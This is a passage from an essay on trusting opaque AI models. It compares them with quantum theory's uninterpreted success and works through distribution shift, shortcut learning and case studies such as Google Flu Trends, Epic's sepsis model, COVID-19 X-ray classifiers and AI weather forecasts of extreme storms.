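Niels Bohr, Heisenberg's mentor, thought that physicists should not expect a picture of what an electron is doing when nobody observes it. Electrons act like particles in some experiments and like waves in others. Bohr held that the ideas of particle and wave both come from the physics of large objects, and that an experiment can reveal only one kind of behavior at a time. He and Heisenberg also argued that a particle's properties have no definite values until somebody measures them. In the example, the electron would have no definite spin along the tilted axis before the measurement.

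Albert Einstein believed that a measurement must find something that was already there. In 1935 he, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen pointed out that physicists can prepare two particles so that measuring one reveals what the same measurement on the other will give, however far away it is. They argued that if the first measurement can't affect the distant particle, that particle must have had its result all along, so quantum theory leaves something out.

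Bohr's side won, although its position is hard to define. Schmid, Yīng and Leifer (2025), in *Copenhagenish interpretations of quantum mechanics*, note that the founders contradicted one another and sometimes themselves. They cite a historical argument that Heisenberg largely invented the idea of a single "Copenhagen interpretation" in the 1950s. They also distinguish Copenhagen-style views from instrumentalism. On their account, Copenhagen-style views hold that quantum theory is complete and that no deeper description of reality exists. An instrumentalist doesn't need to claim this because she only wants the predictions.

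### How physicists set the question aside

The usual slogan for the instrumentalist attitude is "shut up and calculate", which people often credit to Richard Feynman. The physicist David Mermin seems to have coined it in a 1989 magazine column, as a one-sentence summary of what the Copenhagen interpretation meant to him. In *Could Feynman Have Said This?* (2004), Mermin recalls that he was thinking of his Harvard professors, who warned him that he would never get a PhD if he let questions about interpretation distract him. He asked readers for evidence that Feynman had said it first. More than 40 wrote to him, but none had any, as he reported in *Misattribution and the Matthew Effect*.

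Physics teachers had not always taken that attitude. In *Quantum Legacies*, the historian David Kaiser (2020) used lecture notes, exams and textbooks to trace how it spread in the United States. In the 1930s Robert Oppenheimer devoted nearly 20 percent of his Berkeley lecture notes to conceptual problems, and examiners at Caltech asked students what the wavefunction meant physically. By 1953 a Caltech student was complaining that the time he spent on paradoxes had been "of no use in the exam".

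Kaiser connects the change to class sizes. Physics enrolments rose rapidly after the Second World War, and he found that in the early 1950s, the share of course time spent on conceptual puzzles was about one-fifth as large in courses with three times as many students. Textbooks changed too. Leonard Schiff's, which became the standard, introduced Schrödinger's equation on page 21, while David Bohm's, which opened with several chapters on the conceptual difficulties, introduced it on page 191. Of the 6,261 problems in 33 American graduate textbooks published between 1949 and 1979, only about 10 percent required any discussion in words.

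Military money could also explain the shift, since it made up 96 percent of the funding for academic physics research in 1949, according to Kaiser's lecture slides, *Cold War Classroom* (2020). But Lothar Nordheim, who had worked on the atomic bomb and would soon work on the hydrogen bomb, still filled his lectures with conceptual puzzles when he taught a dozen students at Duke in 1950. And essay questions came back when enrolments collapsed around 1970. In 1972, 40 percent of the problems on Stanford's revised exam included essay or short-answer questions, nearly double the proportion in the previous decade.

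This weakens the precedent somewhat. If physicists stopped discussing what quantum theory means partly because essays take a long time to mark, their silence is poor evidence that they had considered the question and found it unimportant.

### The best test

Physicists who kept calculating got extremely good results. The most precise comes from the electron's magnetism, which they express as a number, g/2. In 1928 Paul Dirac combined quantum theory with relativity and predicted that g/2 is exactly 1. Later physicists worked out that the electron's interaction with the surrounding electromagnetic field makes it slightly larger. In 1948 Julian Schwinger calculated the first correction, α/2π, where α, about 1/137, measures the strength of electromagnetism. This correction raises the prediction to roughly 1.001161.

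Fan, Myers and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment*, held a single electron in a magnetic field, at a twentieth of a degree above absolute zero, and compared two frequencies that depend on its spin and its circular motion. They did the analysis without looking at the predicted value. Their result was

g/2 = 1.00115965218059

with an uncertainty of 13 in the last two digits. Schwinger's one-line correction already comes within about 2 parts in a million of this. With all the known corrections, theory and experiment agree to about one part in a trillion, which is like predicting the distance from London to New York to within a tenth of the width of a hair.

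Physicists could compare theory and experiment more precisely if they knew α better. They need its value from other experiments to calculate the prediction, and the two most precise measurements disagree. *Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026) puts the latest gap between theory and experiment at 36 ± 16 parts in 10^14, which is too small to count as a failure of the theory.

### What physicists believe in 2025

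For the centenary of quantum mechanics, the journal Nature asked researchers what they thought the theory meant. *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (Gibney, 2025) reports 1,101 responses. The table lists the most popular interpretations.

| Interpretation | Share | What happens in a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% | A property that was unsettled takes a definite value |
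| Information-based | 17% | The observer's information changes |
| Many worlds | 15% | Every result occurs, each in a separate branch of the universe |
| Pilot wave | 7% | The apparatus reveals a particle that a wave has been guiding along a definite path |
| Spontaneous collapse | 4% | The wavefunction settles on one result by a physical process that needs no observer |
| Relational | 4% | The result holds relative to whatever system the particle interacted with |

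Only 24 percent of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct. The rest considered it merely adequate, or the best they knew of. Forty-seven percent called the wavefunction a mathematical tool, 36 percent said it represents reality at least in part, and 8 percent said it describes our beliefs. Even supporters of the Copenhagen interpretation disagreed with one another about this.

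These percentages are rough. Nature e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers, and those who answered may have been unusually interested in the question. In Gizmodo's *After 100 Years of Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can't Agree on Anything*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin said that some of the survey's categories were misleading and invited contradictory answers. But the lack of agreement is hard to dispute. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) broke the answers down by career stage and found every generation divided.

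### How far the comparison holds

The argument for treating quantum physics as a precedent is that disagreement about what the theory describes has done very little harm to the technology. Nobody designing a transistor or a laser has had to choose between many worlds and pilot waves. If people needed to agree on what a theory describes before relying on it, they would not have built computers yet.

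However, quantum theory differs from an opaque model in that its calculations are public. Every physicist can learn how to get a probability of 75 percent from an angle of 60 degrees, and physicists who disagree completely about reality will write down the same steps. They just have no agreed account of what happens to the electron. With an opaque network, nobody can write down the steps in a form that people can follow, and often nobody knows the mechanism either.

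The difference affects how people check results. In Malone's *AI's black box problem*, the theoretical physicist David Sutherland ranks the ability to reproduce a model's results above the ability to interpret them, which sounds like "shut up and calculate". A person can reproduce the spin calculation with a pencil, but reproducing a model's results may, as Malone points out, require its data, code, architecture and training conditions.

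Because the steps are public, physicists can also work out in advance where an approximation will fail. Schrödinger's equation ignores relativity, which matters when particles move at a good fraction of the speed of light. The innermost electrons of an atom with Z protons move at very roughly Z/137 of that speed. For hydrogen, with one proton, this is less than 1 percent, so the equation works well. For gold, with 79, it is about 58 percent, so physicists can tell without an experiment that they need a better equation. Calculations that leave out relativity predict that gold is silvery. An opaque network's accuracy on light elements would not show physicists that it might fail on gold.

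When a prediction fails, physicists can search the calculation for the cause. For years the measured magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, disagreed with theory. Physicists narrowed the problem to one term, the contribution of particles made of quarks. Science News' *Muons' magnetism matches theory, easing an enduring physics conundrum* reports that a newer way of calculating that term makes the prediction agree with the measurement, although nobody yet knows why some of the experiments behind the older method disagree with each other. If a neural network had made the wrong prediction, physicists might have had no separate term to examine.

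### Two complications

Some quantum calculations, such as the fifth correction to the electron's magnetism, are far too long to do by hand. Fan and colleagues mention two computer evaluations of this correction that differ slightly, for reasons nobody understood at the time. But both teams knew what they were supposed to be calculating and could compare their work piece by piece, so the length of the calculation is less troubling than a rule nobody can state.

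The other complication is more serious, because the rules themselves are vague about measurement. Physicists apply Born's rule when somebody makes a measurement, but the textbook theory doesn't define what counts as one. Eugene Wigner imagined a friend who measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory. The friend sees a definite result, while Wigner, outside, can use the theory to describe the friend and the particle together as a combination of both results. If Wigner could do a delicate enough experiment on the whole laboratory, the two descriptions would predict different outcomes, and he would need a view about what the wavefunction is to choose between them. Nobody can do such an experiment on a person, so the gap hasn't mattered in practice, but it is still a slight exaggeration to say that the rules are clear and only the interpretation is missing.

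### The cost of not asking

In 1964 John Bell found that Einstein's question had consequences physicists could measure. His argument uses only the formula for spin. Physicists can prepare pairs of electrons that always give opposite results when both are measured along the same axis. For axes an angle θ apart, quantum theory predicts opposite results with probability cos²(θ/2). The results should therefore match 25 percent of the time at 60 degrees and 75 percent of the time at 120 degrees.

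Suppose that each electron carries fixed answers for axes at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, as Einstein's view suggests, and that measuring one electron has no effect on the other. The second electron must then carry the reverse of the first one's answers. If the results match when physicists measure the first at 0 degrees and the second at 60, the first electron's answers for 0 and 60 must differ, which happens in 25 percent of pairs. Its answers for 60 and 120 also differ in 25 percent. An electron whose answers for 0 and 120 differ must change its answer at one of those two steps, so the results for 0 and 120 can match in at most 25 + 25 = 50 percent of pairs. Quantum theory predicts that they match in 75 percent.

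No theory in which the answers are fixed and distant particles do not influence each other can match these predictions, provided that the choice of axes is independent of the hidden answers. Experiments, mostly with pairs of photons, have matched the quantum predictions. John Clauser and Stuart Freedman published the first in 1972, and Clauser shared the 2022 Nobel Prize with Alain Aspect and Anton Zeilinger for this line of work.

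At first few physicists paid attention to Bell's theorem, and Clauser struggled to find an academic job. Early work on quantum information met similar trouble. Around 1970 Stephen Wiesner proposed banknotes that nobody could forge, because copying the quantum states inside them would disturb those states. A journal rejected his paper, and it did not appear until 1983. In 1984 Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard used a related idea to send secret keys, and in 1991 Artur Ekert based another method of sending keys on Bell's theorem.

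Baggott (2024), in *'Shut up and calculate'*, blames post-war physicists for creating an unquestioning orthodoxy by suppressing questions they thought too philosophical. It is hard to say how much this delayed progress, because the experiments were difficult and unforgeable quantum banknotes would have sounded far-fetched in 1970 whatever physicists thought of Bohr's ideas. Still, a field in which young researchers can lose their jobs for choosing the wrong questions will probably miss some good ones. Kaiser describes a Berkeley theorist whose department let him go in the early 1950s because his abstract research was unsuitable for PhD projects.

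A minority of physicists who kept asking what quantum theory means would have been enough. Renato Renner, who studies the foundations of the theory, told Gibney that there is nothing wrong with just calculating, and that "we wouldn't have a quantum computer if everyone was like me". AI may now make it easier to both calculate and study the foundations. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, suggests that physicists may be able to calculate less and return, at least for a while, to more conceptual work.

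### What the precedent licenses

Quantum physics shows that people can responsibly act on a theory and build on it without agreeing on what it describes. That rules out a very strict demand for understanding, but not the one Heidari and Mohseni defend, because physicists can meet most of its conditions for most quantum predictions. *The Industrialization of Research* raises the concern that AI could generate theories that scientists couldn't argue about, extend or recognise as broken. Physicists have been doing all three with quantum theory since the 1920s.

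The precedent also covers AI systems that calculate within a theory people already have. Kagan-Kans describes a test in which the physicist Suvrat Raju and his colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. It seemed to get nearly 90 percent right. When they showed it the human solutions to the problems it had apparently missed, it found subtle errors in those solutions, and its corrected score was 49 out of 50. Physicists could accept these corrections without trusting the model, because they could check them using the same rules they had used to write the solutions.

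The precedent of quantum physics supports relying on an opaque model that has learned its own rules, but less broadly than we rely on quantum theory. A biologist who uses a well-tested network to predict protein shapes can ignore the debate about whether it represents folding, much as a chip designer ignores the debate about the wavefunction. But the chip designer can also use quantum theory to calculate what will happen in a transistor unlike any that exists. The biologist has only the network's record of past predictions, so she needs to test it again when she moves to an unfamiliar kind of protein.

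Physics has a closer precedent for her situation, from before quantum theory. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the wavelengths of the visible light that hydrogen gives off:

wavelength = 364.6 nanometres × n² / (n² − 4)

With n = 3, Balmer's formula gives 656.3 nanometres, the red line in hydrogen's spectrum, and n = 4, 5 and 6 give the other three lines he started from. It also fitted lines that astronomers had found in starlight. Nobody could explain why it worked until Bohr proposed his model of the atom in 1913. For those 28 years, physicists had good reason to trust the formula for hydrogen. It did not give the wavelengths for sodium, so they had to measure those in the laboratory.

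## Why successful models fail outside the range they were tested in

Anyone who applied Balmer's hydrogen formula to sodium could discover the mistake by measuring the light sodium emits. Other failures are harder to notice. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted a program that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before researchers at one of them showed that it missed two-thirds of the cases there.

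### How a good model becomes wrong

For small angles, measured in radians, the sine of x is almost equal to x. At x = 0.2 the sine is 0.1987, so the rule "sin x = x" is off by only 0.7 percent. Someone could test a million values between 0 and 0.2 without finding an error as large as 1 percent. But at x = 1 the rule's answer is 19 percent too high, and at x = 3, where the sine is 0.141, it is about 21 times the true value.

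Models that learn from data have the same weakness. Training fits a model to a joint distribution, which is how often each combination of an input X and an outcome Y occurs:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X) is how common each input is, and P(Y | X) is how likely each outcome is for a given input. In the sine example, only P(X) changed, because somebody started using larger angles. Statisticians call a change in P(X) alone covariate shift. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones.

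In concept shift, the relation between input and outcome changes instead. Suppose another laboratory records its angles in degrees. Its numbers may also lie between 0 and 0.2, but the sine of 0.1 degrees is about 0.0017, so the rule's answer is 57 times too large. The inputs look like the ones in the test, so nobody could notice the problem from them. *Explanation Shift* (2023) argues more generally that watching a model's inputs and predictions isn't enough to detect that the model has got worse. Somebody has to compare the predictions with what happened.

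A model may also have learned a shortcut, a rule that works on its training and test data but fails elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, size (the moons were smaller) or position, and all three rules would have scored equally well on pictures laid out like the training ones. It used position, and when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing.

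Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that seemed to detect pneumonia on X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token that the hospital's staff placed in the picture. Suppose that 80 percent of the scans from one hospital and 2 percent of those from another show pneumonia. If each hospital supplies half the scans, a program that flags every scan from the first hospital and none from the second is right 89 percent of the time without using any information about the lungs. The program would be useless at a third hospital, because every scan there comes from the same place.

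Finally, people may change the outcome by acting on a prediction. Perdomo and colleagues named this problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of a navigation system that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road is no longer the fastest. They also describe school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If a model correctly picks out 100 students who would have dropped out, and the extra help leads 40 of them to graduate, the model will appear to have been wrong about those 40.

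People often can't tell from the statistics alone which of these has happened. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital, where the inputs look different. Researchers try the standard remedy for covariate shift, giving more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones. It doesn't help, because the second hospital's monitors give different readings for the same patient and need to be recalibrated. This may be one reason automatic corrections have disappointed in practice. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites a comparison in which several of the best methods did not improve predictions of deaths at new hospitals.

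Most models lose some accuracy when they are used in a new setting, but usually not all of it. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, of which 81 percent were less accurate on outside data. Nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 on the AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it.

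### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008, using people's searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor about flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published that figure, but about two weeks late. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 past data points from the CDC and based the model on 45 terms that matched well.

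With 50 million candidate terms, some will match by accident. If one unrelated term in a million happened to rise and fall with flu, that would be 50 terms, more than the whole model used. The engineers found such terms and removed them by hand, including searches about high school basketball, which is also played in winter. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) calls the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". That version completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual seasons.

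Google updated the model that year, but its estimates went wrong again. They were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, and in early 2013 the journal Nature reported that they were more than double the CDC's. Many people thought frightening news coverage had led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues think this can't explain two years of errors, since earlier scares hadn't caused errors like these. They suspect Google's changes to its search engine. In June 2011 Google began suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 it began offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes could have produced more flu searches for the same amount of flu, which would be a concept shift. The evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published the 45 terms and outsiders couldn't rerun the model.

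Regular checks against outcomes would have prevented most of the later errors. One week's error helped predict the next week's, so Google could have corrected the estimates as the CDC's figures came in. Lazer and colleagues made this correction and added older CDC figures to the model, which cut the average error by 52 percent. A forecast from the older CDC figures alone had a 36 percent smaller error than Flu Trends.

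Understanding the formula better wouldn't have helped much, because Google's engineers could already read every term in it. They would have needed to understand why people search for things. Someone who took the basketball searches as a sign that the model was tracking winter might have expected it to miss a spring epidemic. Anticipating that failure would have been valuable, because early warning matters most at the start of a pandemic, when checks that run two weeks late are least useful.

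Google revised the model again in October 2013 and stopped publishing its estimates in 2015. In *Twitter*, a reply to critics, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) stressed that not every project using such data has these problems.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells health-record software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The model was essentially a weighted sum of facts from the patient's record, so it was far simpler than a neural network, but Epic kept it proprietary.

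In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but they measured 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and only 843 of those patients had sepsis, about one in eight. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Doctors had often already noticed the cases it caught, and only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time.

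*Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's IHPI, attributes the gap to the data that Epic used. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and counted sepsis as starting when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. It also used antibiotics as an input, although a doctor who orders them for suspected sepsis no longer needs the warning. The Michigan team counted only scores from before a doctor intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis.

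The model had therefore passed a test on a question of little use to hospitals. Its performance also varied widely from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs in outside tests from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, as good as Epic's best figure.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train on their own patients. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis based on organ damage, and it combines many small decision trees instead of adding up weights. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version did better at all four.

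| Health system | AUC, new version | Alert level that catches 60% of cases (scale 0–100) | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The differences between hospitals still matter. If Michigan had copied Emory's alert level of 37, it would have missed more than 40 percent of its cases. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one.

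Any hospital could have found the original problem by comparing alerts with outcomes, as Michigan did with records it already had. This didn't require reading the model's weights, and the improved version is harder to read than the original. But anyone who knew how Epic defined sepsis could have predicted the problem before the first alert. We can't tell how much the new definition contributed to the improvement, because Epic changed the type of model and where it was trained at the same time.

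Sepsis also shows how outcome checks can go wrong. Wong, Currey and colleagues could count a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered antibiotics and a test for infection. An alert may prompt those orders and so appear correct whether or not the patient has sepsis. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after hospitals switched versions, which suggests that this effect was small in their study. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes the opposite error, in which doctors act on a correct alert and prevent the illness. If a model correctly flags 100 patients and doctors prevent the illness in 40 of them, the records will show 40 false alarms. A company that retrained the model on those records would teach it that such patients are safe.

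### COVID-19 X-ray classifiers

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) questions these results because most of the teams had taken all their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and all their healthy ones from another. A network could then separate the two groups perfectly using any consistent difference between the sources, however trivial.

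The researchers built a similar collection with 408 COVID-19 scans, mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and about 112,000 other scans from a single American hospital. They trained networks on it as the earlier teams had. The networks did very well on new scans from the same collection, but lost half their predictive performance on scans from Spain. Simpler models had the same problem, including one that took a weighted sum of features from an existing network.

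The networks might also have done badly because "positive" meant different things in the two sets of scans. Scans in scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish patients had tested positive in a laboratory and might have had normal-looking lungs. To check this, the researchers counted a Spanish scan as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it. The networks still did badly, so the difference in definition wasn't the main cause.

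To find out what the networks were using, the researchers mapped the parts of each picture that most affected the answer. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the picture and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, which looked different in the two sources. The researchers then swapped the letters between a COVID-19 scan and a healthy one. This multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the healthy patient by about a million, far more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

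Testing at another hospital exposed the failure, but not all of the shortcuts. The COVID-19 patients were positioned differently from the others in both the American and the Spanish collections, so a network that used position would have kept some of its accuracy when moved from one collection to the other. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. A good score at a new hospital can therefore come partly from a shortcut that also works there.

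A network that predicts COVID-19 from scans by recognising the patient's sex can mislead a doctor even when its predictions are right, if she combines them with other evidence. Suppose COVID-19 is more common in men, and she uses this to put a man's chance of having it at 20 percent. The network's result then doubles the odds, from 1:4 to 1:2, and she raises her estimate to 33 percent. But the network has only recognised his sex, so she has counted the same evidence twice. A hospital that checked only how often the network was right would not notice this error.

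These networks probably did little harm. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) quotes DeGrave as saying that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests. A hospital could also have used those tests to check the network within days. Later work has focused on the images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast revealed the correct answer in one popular public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had put together.

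### How much checking against outcomes can do

Checks work well when outcomes arrive quickly. Suppose a hospital checks 100 random predictions a month and investigates if it finds ten or more errors. If the model's error rate jumps from 5 to 15 percent, the hospital has about a 94 percent chance of catching the change in the first month. While the error rate stays at 5 percent, the hospital will investigate unnecessarily about once every three years.

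Errors accumulate in the meantime. If the hospital uses the model on 2,000 patients a month, the change causes about 200 extra errors before anyone notices. If the model predicts five-year survival, the outcomes aren't known for 60 months, and the number of extra errors could reach 12,000. Checks also can't undo the first error, and even one may be too many if the model controls something like a power station.

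For Flu Trends and the Epic model, outcomes arrived within weeks, so ongoing checks would probably have limited the damage. But few people run such checks. *From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated after deployment. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9 percent of the healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration came with plans for monitoring after release. A reliabilist who recommends an opaque model because hospitals can monitor it should therefore ask whether those hospitals are likely to do so.

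### Well-understood models fail too

Someone might object that understanding a model doesn't protect against this kind of failure, because people understood many of the models that failed. Google's engineers could read their formula, the first Epic model was a weighted sum, and astronomers who knew Newton's laws thoroughly still searched for the nonexistent planet Vulcan.

It's true that understanding a model doesn't stop it from failing. But it can tell people where to expect a failure, as with Schrödinger's equation and gold. The same goes for the sine, whose full formula is

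sin x = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − …

The rule "sin x = x" drops every term of the Taylor series for sin x after the first, so its relative error is roughly x²/6, which reaches 1 percent at about x = 0.24. A mathematician can therefore work out where to stop using the rule without testing any values.

That knowledge comes from understanding sines, though. The rule "the answer is x" is easy to follow, but studying it wouldn't reveal where it fails. The medical cases are similar. Knowing how doctors record sepsis or how researchers had collected the X-rays would have helped most, and people can use that knowledge to question an opaque model as well as a simple one. DeGrave and colleagues suspected a shortcut before they had examined any network. These cases give us less reason to insist on readable models and more reason to keep people who understand the subject.

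Such people can warn only of limits they know about. No astronomer in 1859 could have calculated where Newton's theory would fail, because the calculation required Einstein's theory. For unknown limits, people have to rely on checks and caution when they try something new.

### How to find out which safeguard works

These three cases can't show which safeguard works best, because they are famous failures and failures are easy to explain afterwards. A fair comparison would start before anyone knew the results and include models that didn't fail.

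Suppose 200 hospitals are each about to start using a different model. One team can examine the models in any way it likes. A second team can't look inside them, but learns how the developers collected the data and how each hospital works. Both teams write down which models they expect to fail and under what conditions. A third team makes no predictions and compares each model's output with actual outcomes every month.

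If 50 models failed and the second team had predicted 40 of those failures with only 10 false alarms, knowledge of the subject would be enough to predict most failures. If the first team had predicted another eight that the second missed, that would be good evidence that looking inside models helps too. If both teams did little better than chance, but the monthly checks caught 45 failures before they hurt many patients, reliabilists would be right that checking is usually enough. The false alarms matter as much as the successes, because a team could name all 50 by predicting that every model would fail.

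A randomised trial could then measure the effect on patients. Some hospitals would have experts examine each model before use, others would run monthly checks, and a third group would do both. The results might differ between kinds of model, so the trial should include some models whose outcomes take years to appear.

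## How AI weather and protein models do on unfamiliar cases

Many people already rely on AI models that predict the weather and the shapes of proteins, though nobody can fully explain these models. Both kinds have excellent records on familiar cases, and researchers have also tested them on cases unlike their training data. In one test, researchers left the strongest hurricanes out of a weather model's training data so that those storms would be unfamiliar.

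### How an AI model forecasts the weather

A conventional forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that combines observations with an earlier short-range forecast. A supercomputer then solves equations for air, heat and moisture to work out what happens next. Most AI models start from the same analysis but replace the equations with a neural network. If x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, and M is the trained network, then

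x(t + 6 hours) ≈ M(x(t))

The forecaster feeds each output back into the network, so 40 six-hour steps give a ten-day forecast. Developers train the network on several decades of past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines past observations with a physics-based model. A trained network can run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physics-based model, so forecasters can quickly produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly from one another. If 20 of 50 forecasts have rain in Paris, the chance of rain is about 40 percent.

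The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running its own AI model, AIFS, operationally in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that summer. According to ECMWF, the AI ensemble scored up to 25 percent better than its physics-based ensemble, but worse for some conditions high in the atmosphere. ECMWF launched a second version in May 2026, alongside an upgrade to the physics-based system (ECMWF, 2026). The American weather agency, NOAA, also runs AI models, including an ensemble that combines AI and physics-based forecasts. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that this combination consistently beat both the AI-only and the physics-only ensembles in early tests. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3* supplies forecasts to Google Search and Maps, so many people use AI forecasts without knowing it.

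ECMWF's May upgrade caused a small distribution shift. It changed the physics-based system that produces the analyses AIFS starts from, and so changed the network's inputs. ECMWF prepared by training the new version of AIFS partly on trial output from the upgraded system. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that this helped, but some scores still got worse, most of all in the Arctic. ECMWF could see the problem because it could compare both versions' forecasts with the actual weather.

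### Training without the strongest hurricanes

A model's training data may contain nothing like the worst storm it will have to forecast. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, using the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and FourCastNet, an AI weather model that takes fairly little computing power to train. Lower air pressure at the centre of a hurricane means a stronger storm, so they removed every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This took out roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data.

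A model trained on less data might do worse for that reason alone, so they also made a training set of the same size that kept the strong storms and left out other moments at random. Another set lacked strong storms only in the western Pacific, and another only in the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each of the five training sets, including the full data, from different random starting points. They then tested all 25 networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

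Hurricane Lee, in 2023, strengthened so fast that its winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. The networks trained on the full data and those trained with random data removed both forecast this fairly well, though about a day late, and nearly all of their forecasts reached Category 5. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong hurricanes, Lee weakened at first and then recovered slowly, and its pressure never fell below 980 hectopascals in five days. The results were the same for the other storms. Even when the researchers started the forecast from a storm already stronger than anything in the training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken.

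The networks trained without strong storms did as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather and weaker hurricanes, and they predicted the paths of strong hurricanes about as well. Someone choosing between the networks by the usual scores would have had no reason to avoid the ones that would miss a Category 5 hurricane.

The networks' training data included equally low pressures outside the tropics, in winter storms, but this didn't help. Heat from condensing water drives hurricanes, and their winds strengthen reliably as their pressure falls. Winter storms form differently and can combine low pressure with light winds. Training on strong hurricanes from another ocean did help. The networks trained without strong Pacific storms still forecast that Pacific storms would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 storms they did about as well as the networks trained on the full data. In their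 summary for a general audience, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report a similar result for extreme rain. AI models could forecast it in a region that had never had it if it was common elsewhere.

It is tempting to conclude that the networks failed because they hadn't learned the physics, but the experiment doesn't quite support this. In a real hurricane, the pressure force pulling air inwards roughly balances the effects of rotation:

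g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here g is gravity, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the fully trained networks' forecasts violated this balance about as badly as the other networks' forecasts did, but they predicted the storms' strength much better. A model can apparently forecast a familiar kind of storm well while getting some basic physics wrong.

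Sun and colleagues tested only one, rather old model, but they expected others to fail in the same way because they learn in the same way. Current models have seen many Category 5 hurricanes, so the experiment is a warning about storms far stronger than any since 1979. Smart Cities Dive (April 2026) quoted Hassanzadeh as saying that a model that has never seen such an event "is unlikely to predict one reliably".

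### Record-breaking weather

Record-breaking weather lets researchers test AI models on unfamiliar conditions without retraining them. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared three leading AI models with HRES, ECMWF's most detailed physics-based forecast. They divided the world's land into small cells and looked for temperatures and winds in 2020 that were more extreme than any in the same cell and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them neighbouring readings from the same event.

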